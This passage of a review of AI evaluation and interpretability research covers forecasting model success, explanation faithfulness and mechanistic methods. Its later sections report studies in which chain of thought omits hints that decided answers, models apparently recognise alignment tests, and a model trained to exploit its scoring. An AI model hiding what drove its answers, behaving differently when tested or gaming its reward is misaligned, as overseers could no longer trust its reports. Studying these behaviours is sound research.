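where k sets how steep the fall is. The model's ability A is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the curve, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone made hundreds of copies of the hardest questions and added them to the test, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

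These profiles explain some puzzling results. A version of Qwen with 14 billion weights scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K problems have reasoning demands of 0 to 2, while typical problems in the harder half of OlymMATH have demands of 4 or 5. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easier half of OlymMATH, which requires more reasoning but less scientific knowledge.

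Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each model, a separate program that predicts whether the model will answer a given question correctly. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its only inputs were the 19 numbers for the question. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

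The table gives each assessor's AUROC, the chance that the assessor assigns a higher forecast to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong (0.5 is guessing). The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
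| Question text, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures. They did better than it on unfamiliar tasks, and on new benchmarks the embeddings did no better than guessing. The forecasts from the ratings were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates of the model being predicted by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

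Good calibration helps predict how many answers will be correct, while a high AUROC helps identify which ones. If the hospital has 1,000 questions, each with a well-calibrated forecast of 90%, it can expect about 900 correct answers but will not know which ones are wrong. An assessor that gave every question the model's average score could be perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

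The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports how predictable each model was. GPT-4o was the most predictable on familiar tasks, at 0.88, and fell only to 0.83 on new benchmarks. It was also the most predictable model for the two text-based assessors, which suggests that this result isn't just an artefact of GPT-4o having rated the questions. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that the assessors' training data lacked variety and included too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Stronger models will fail on even fewer of these questions, which matters for anyone using a newer model. The researchers plan to extend the scales upwards.

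Zhou and colleagues call their account explanatory and even causal. It does more than restate a failure, because they estimate a model's ability from many questions and can use that estimate to predict how it will do on others. But it isn't a mechanistic explanation. Saying that a model failed because its reasoning ability is 4.2 and the question required 5 doesn't explain what happened inside the model, much as a pupil's exam grades don't show how the pupil worked out an answer.

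The scales also measure only whether a model can do a task. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the paper's co-authors hopes to extend the method to propensities, what a model tends to do. The hospital would need this extension to predict, for instance, when a model that knows the right warning will leave it out.

### Setting aside the questions a model may get wrong

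Forecasts for single questions are most useful when someone can act on them. The hospital could use an assessor to decide which questions go to the model and which go straight to a pharmacist. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for this use in *PredictaBoard*. They argue that a less accurate system can be safer if its failures are predictable. A self-driving car that reliably detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night can hand over to a human driver at dusk, whereas if a car fails less often but at random, the driver can't tell when to take over.

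PredictaBoard scores a model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly, and the pair rejects questions below some threshold. Raising the threshold should leave fewer questions and a lower error rate. The main measure is the share of questions the pair can keep while holding the error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an assessor picks out 400 of which the model gets 380 right. The pair can then keep 40% of questions at an error rate of 5%, and people must handle the other 600.

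The assessor is not allowed to use the model's answer. This avoids running the model on questions it will fail and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from influencing the forecast. The assessor may use the model's activations on the question, but the assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues tried used only the question's text. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers and 41 models, which gave 492 assessor-model pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and tested them on the rest. They also tested them on unfamiliar material from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because they are difficult for language models.

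Even on MMLU-Pro, most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor could keep a good share of questions at a 20% error rate. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor below 5%. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, and different pairs did best.

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the largest prediction errors of their best model-assessor pair, which used GPT-4o. The assessor was most confident that GPT-4o would get short, simple-looking questions right, but GPT-4o got some of them wrong. The assessor was least confident about long questions, many of them on law or engineering, and GPT-4o got some of those right. A person predicting GPT-4o's performance might well have made the same mistakes.

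These results seem much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare. GPT-4o's accuracy on their benchmarks ranged from 27% to 99%, so an assessor could do fairly well just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. That probably explains why even simple word embeddings reached 0.81 on their familiar tasks. Within a single benchmark, the assessor has to tell apart similar-looking questions, and a pharmacist's questions about drugs are probably closer to this harder case. But Pacchiardi and colleagues meant their assessors as a starting point for other researchers, so the low scores don't show how well a better assessor could do.

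### How people judge where a model will succeed

Most users have no assessor, so they try a model on a few questions and decide from the answers what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

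For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to have an effect. The changes in expectations were regular enough for a program to predict. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and newer models did.

This pattern can make a stronger model worse in practice. If h(x) is how often people give a model question x, and t(x) is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the accuracy that users experience is

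Σ h(x) · t(x)

A better model raises t, but it may also change h. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, so people use it only for arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. Users who see it solve a multivariable problem conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If they give it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets 200 out of 300 right, while the first model correctly answers every question its users ask. Users therefore see more errors from the second model, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

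Vafa and colleagues then used their data to estimate which questions people would give to real models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes did little harm, but worse when mistakes were so serious that people would use a model only where they felt sure of it. A few good answers from a model such as GPT-4 made people overconfident about what else it could do. The estimates are based on survey answers about unnamed models, and people who have worked with one model for months may judge it better.

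Later studies give little reason to think that people are good at predicting which tasks a model will get right. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's 2024 forecasting game, in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. They also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a model's explanation could not reliably judge whether its answer was correct. A pharmacist who has seen the model handle ten difficult drug interactions well should therefore be cautious about assuming it will handle the easy ones.

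### What a model's own explanation adds

A user can also ask the model why it gave an answer. If the explanation is accurate, it should help the user predict the model's answers to related questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

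Researchers use a form of counterfactual simulation to test whether a model's explanations help observers predict its answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual version, in which an observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the answer to an altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares how accurately observers, both humans and language models, predict with and without the explanation. If the explanation lowers their accuracy, it has misled them. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because observers who could already predict the model well have little room to improve. In open-ended tasks such as summarization, an explanation won't let an observer predict the exact wording, but it may narrow the possibilities, for instance to summaries that mention a particular event.

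The results so far conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an experiment with two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Five other models served as observers, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen models' explanations did not improve the observers' predictions at first. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their answers, and these claims were often wrong. A strong observer can probably predict a good deal from the conversation alone, so relying on a false claim reduces its accuracy more.

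Mayne and colleagues (2026) had reported a positive result, and *Would this change your answer?* suggests that different tasks may explain the disagreement. Until someone settles this, a user can't assume that a fluent explanation will help, or that training a model to explain itself will make its explanations more reliable.

Chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, may leave out something that influenced the answer as much as the written reasoning did. It might still seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates its answer from this text as well as from the question, so the text can affect the answer. An observer can also often predict the answer from it.

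In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what decided its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The experiment shows that a coherent chain of thought can omit what decided the answer, though the rates may be higher or lower for newer models.

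Like the story of the calculator's lookup table, a model's explanation can help predict its answers without describing how the model computed them. Suppose a pharmacist mentions that a consultant considers two drugs safe together, and the model agrees, explaining that the body breaks them down in different ways. The explanation may be good pharmacology, and the pharmacist could use it to predict the model's answers about other pairs of drugs. Those predictions would be right most of the time, because the model usually gives the textbook answer. But if the consultant's opinion decided this answer, the model would have answered differently had the pharmacist not mentioned it.

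A simulation test would reveal this only if one of the altered questions left out the consultant's remark. Researchers can test the influences they think of, as the Anthropic researchers did with their hints, but a real prompt contains many details that might matter. An explanation can therefore pass every test on a chosen set of questions and still be false. To find out whether it is true, researchers need evidence about the model's computation.

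## Finding mechanisms inside a model and checking them

To explain a model mechanistically, researchers first study its weights and activations and guess what the parts do. Then they change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the guess implies. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods along these lines, into observation and intervention. An intervention changes an internal activation while the model runs, and an ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. These methods have worked best on networks small enough for people to study every part.

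### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The sum starts again from zero at 113, as the hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these, getting all of them right while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

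Nobody had shown the network a method for adding. According to Nanda and colleagues, it learned to place each number a on a circle:

a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is a frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. When k is 1, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

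The network stores sines and cosines, not angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities for a sum. Its attention and its neurons together compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score. With k = 1 the margin would be tiny, since an answer off by one still scores 0.998 out of 1. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

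The first evidence for this account came from observation. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the table that turns each number into activations. Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

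The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network depended on these patterns. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the researchers' formula did not change accuracy. They also removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that correspond to a sine and a cosine for each frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

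This explanation predicts what damage to particular parts of the network will do. It isn't needed to predict the network's answers, which can be found by adding. Nanda and colleagues also used it to study earlier stages of training, measuring how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how much worse it performed without them. The mechanism formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. Even with these measurements, the researchers had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

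*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports traces of the method in networks that never succeed at the task. These networks trained on so many wrong answers that they scored only 0.40% on the test. The researchers took the positions of the waves from their weights, supplied the rest of the design themselves, and built idealised networks that scored 95.8%. The original weights must therefore have contained the key quantities, although the original networks could not use them.

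It is less clear why training leads to waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that existing theory assumes part of what it should explain, because it describes the weights as waves from the start.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two different algorithms. Networks with ordinary attention added the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock. In other networks, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. These networks seemed to take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

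midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line. The lines divide the circle into slices, so the researchers call this method the Pizza. Unlike the Clock, it can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers in each pair are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

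If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The networks with fixed attention showed this pattern. After the researchers isolated a single circle in one of them, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles are weak on different sums.

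Removing an important frequency would damage a network under either account, so this ablation could not have distinguished them. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish them because they found a quantity that should differ between the two accounts, the effect of the distance between the numbers.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more general method rather than two algorithms. In this method, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

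Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to the neurons. In both networks, those inputs formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza account predicts. If their conclusion is right, the original account of how these networks combine the angles was wrong for almost three years, even though the network had only one block and the task was well understood. The findings about circles and frequencies still stand.

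### Neurons that mix meanings

Researchers studying a language model have no formula to look for, and they must first decide what counts as a part. The neuron is the obvious candidate, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

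For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is involved in all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. When only B is present, the activations measure 1 along B's direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A later part of the network that ignores negative values can therefore recognise B. When A and B are present together, the measurements along their directions both fall to 0.5, so the arrangement works best if few concepts occur at once. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that neurons come closer to having single meanings than most researchers had believed, but researchers have mostly designed the methods of the past few years on the assumption of superposition.

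A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the separate concepts. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain, it takes in a list of activations, converts it into a longer list in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs the original from that. In a standard version, x is the list of activations, f is the longer list, and x̂ is the reconstruction:

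f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training sets W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many active entries. Raising λ reduces the number of active entries for each input but makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would have three entries, one for each of A, B and C.

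Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly and give it a name such as "Texas". Observing these activations doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature while the model generates text, which they call steering. Lee and colleagues report that steering's results vary widely from one input to another, and that it sometimes fails or changes other behaviour.

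### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not explain how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to trace these connections. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of a model's neurons. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then ran the model with the transcoder in place of the neurons and called the result a replacement model.

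For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, 50% is low for a model meant to stand in for the original. Small errors at each layer add up as the calculation proceeds.

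To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and hold the attention fixed at its original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers built it to match. As they point out, this does not guarantee that the two use the same mechanism. The advantage is that each feature's effect on a later one becomes simple to calculate:

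effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the prompt's tokens to the answer. In one example, the prompt introduced the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" and began its acronym with an N, and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, in which features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these led to features that promote "DAG". Other features represented being inside an acronym that had started with N.

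A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. The researchers keep only the most influential parts, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which people must group and interpret.

Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, "National" has very little effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through attention, which the graph leaves out. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on the work, only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. At that rate, the hospital could not rely on a graph to explain a particular dangerous answer.

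Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing the strength of features in the original model. The effects generally matched what the graphs implied, with some deviations. Anthropic later released tools for making such graphs for open models. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

### Words a model is ready to say

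A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. They measure how a small change to this list h at layer ℓ would affect the final list, for the same token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

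J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by this table of numbers carries it directly to the end of the model, skipping the layers between. The usual output step then turns it into scores for tokens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is a rescaling and U is the model's table for scoring tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would tend to make the model say, on average across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

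In alignment tests, the lens sometimes detected words such as "fake" and "fictional", as though the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The lens also detected "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored.

There is some causal evidence that the model uses these representations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. They can also swap the strengths of two words in an activation without changing the rest of it. The blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a modest independent check.

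Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. It does not detect most of a model's features. So if a pharmacist mentions a consultant's opinion and the word "consultant" does not appear in the lens, that is weak evidence that the opinion had no influence.

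### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

All of these methods produce guesses that need testing. The simplest test is ablation, which removes part of the model, but the result can depend on what replaces that part. Setting an activation to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often substitute the average value. Nanda and colleagues tried both on a connection that bypasses the neurons in their network. The loss rose slightly, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zero and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the average, but accuracy stayed the same.

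Ablation can show that a model depends on a component without showing what information the component carries. Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes.

To test whether the consultant's opinion made the model call the two drugs safe, researchers could run the pharmacist's question again with a neutral remark of the same length in its place. Let d be the score for "avoid" minus the score for "safe". If d is 3 with the neutral remark and −2 with the consultant's opinion, the opinion has reversed the answer. The researchers then copy one component's activations from the neutral run into the other. If d rises from −2 to 1, the share of the effect that this component accounts for is

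(1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

This is evidence about what caused the answer, which the model's own explanation might have left out. But the shares for different components may not add up to one, because components interact.

Causal abstraction uses patching to test a whole algorithm. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe it as the theory that one causal model can be a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that it computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that certain activations hold S. They choose a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 9). In the algorithm, they keep the base input but replace S with its value from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, they copy those activations from the source run into the base run.

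If the hypothesis is right, the network's output will be 12. If those activations hold b + c instead, the output will be 1 + 14 = 15. If they have nothing to do with the sum, it will remain 6. Ordinary testing could not distinguish these cases, because adding the numbers in either order gives the same total.

Researchers repeat the swap for N pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

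IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The expression in brackets is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. If they match for 180 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 90%.

An explanation can pass such a test and cover only part of the route from prompt to answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to whatever came after an earlier "A". Some researchers want mechanistic interpretability to require the complete path, including how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B". Few published explanations meet this standard. Such gaps make outputs harder to predict because an unexplained part of the path may change the answer.

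### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A more fundamental objection is that the tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one, they found dozens of circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit in hundreds of ways on average.

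One source of this ambiguity is the choice of when a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if "on" means an activation of at least 1, and AND if it means an activation of 2. The network's behaviour may be compatible with both choices.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses a similar case from published research, in which researchers gave two apparently valid but incompatible explanations of networks that had learned to combine reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, one team extended the method of adding angles to this task, while another trained networks under identical conditions and concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into classes called cosets.

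*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) raises a problem for causal abstraction itself. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible rule can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, such rules reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task, so the match in effect came from the rule rather than the model.

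One reply is to allow only simple rules, such as those that read each variable from a single direction. This would exclude the most absurd matches. But it assumes that models represent things in simple ways, which the test can't confirm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, because several may work equally well if the aim is to predict or control a model. Their position is close to the instrumentalist's view of the calculator's imaginary lookup table, and it has the same weakness on untested inputs.

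Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between explanations by their "virtues", such as simplicity and success on data collected after someone proposed the explanation. They also want an explanation to be hard to vary, so that no small adjustment would improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

Favouring simplicity penalises an explanation that needs a special exception for every result that doesn't fit. Researchers find that current methods often neglect simplicity, but they acknowledge that different measures of it can rank explanations differently.

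Several explanations of a model may fit the evidence today, but a better experiment may rule some of them out. For example, two algorithms proposed to explain how networks do modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza, both pass some tests, but researchers found others on which they differ. For a large language model, nobody knows how many candidate explanations remain or which experiment would separate them.

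### Features that depend on the data

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations a model produces on a chosen collection of text, and a different collection can give different features. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used conversations in chat format to find a feature for refusing harmful requests. The feature did not carry over when they ran the same model on ordinary web text.

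Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates sentences into Spanish. In the text that researchers use to study it, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words. It might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. That text doesn't distinguish between the two, so the researchers need sentences about men who aren't doctors or women who are.

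Better data sometimes helps, but an explanation is most useful when it applies to inputs nobody has collected yet. If a feature's meaning changes with the kind of text, its name describes only what it does on familiar text.

### What analysis of a microprocessor missed

Researchers can't usually check an explanation of a brain or a language model against the full truth. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by using a chip that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and then studied it the way neuroscientists study brains.

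In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn. Some were necessary for one game, such as Donkey Kong, but not for the others. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that the one game uses differently, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that those parts specialise in that game. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but this too revealed little about how the chip works.

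The comparison is a warning about ablation in particular. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could repeat every experiment exactly, so better access to a language model will not by itself solve the problem. A defender can reply that patching and interchange interventions test claims about specific calculations, which disabling one transistor at a time does not. The modular-addition work also shows that people can sometimes recover a real algorithm from weights, but those researchers recognised the waves and already knew the trigonometry. For the chip, the right concepts were registers, adders and clock cycles, and none of the standard analyses would have suggested them to someone who did not already know them.

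### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, comparing detectors based on sparse-autoencoder features with linear probes, which learn a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of message they had not seen in training, where the feature-based detectors did worse. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

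This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders when researchers already have labelled examples of the concept they are looking for. It is weaker evidence against using them for exploration, because a linear probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled.

The same group broadened the argument in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition, and his colleagues wrote that they were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They would choose practical safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and measure their progress by results on tasks. In their view, researchers can easily mistake a satisfying explanation for a useful one, and testing explanations on objective tasks exposes the mistake.

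Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of fully understanding a network in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He accepts that this is difficult, but thinks it would show why a failure happened and be more likely to remain useful as models change. He points to work in which he and his colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits were small enough for people to read. But such models are inefficient to train and much less capable than the largest ones.

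The two programmes disagree mainly about how soon full understanding could arrive and whether partial understanding is enough in the meantime. If Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles have one main function holds up, the ambitious programme has a better starting point than it seemed to have in 2025. It would still have to explain how the parts work together, and it lacks an agreed measure of success. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a measure that requires calculating a network's output statistics from its weights. The pragmatic programme can measure success more easily, for example by whether a model's internals improve forecasts of its behaviour on new inputs. But a good forecast may come from a direction in the activations whose role in the model nobody can explain.

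## Using a model's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs

An explanation can pass many intervention tests without helping anyone predict what the intact model will do. The hospital will use its model intact and wants to know how the model will answer new questions. A few groups have directly tested whether researchers can predict a model's outputs on new inputs from what they see inside it on familiar ones.

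### Two rules that fit the same examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. They chose the training strings so that two different rules would give every one of them the same label. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. The counting rule labels a string of n symbols true if it has equal numbers of each:

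o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes |
| ((() | False | False | Yes |
|)( | True | False | No |

The last string has two brackets of each kind, but its third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues kept all such strings for a test of 1,000 new inputs. They counted "false" as the right answer, so a model scores 100% if it always follows the nesting rule and 0% if it always follows the counting rule. This scoring is a convention, since nothing in the training data favours either rule.

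The models had one to three layers and at most about 153,000 weights. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. All 270 models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored 90% or more. Nobody could have distinguished these two groups from their scores on familiar strings alone.

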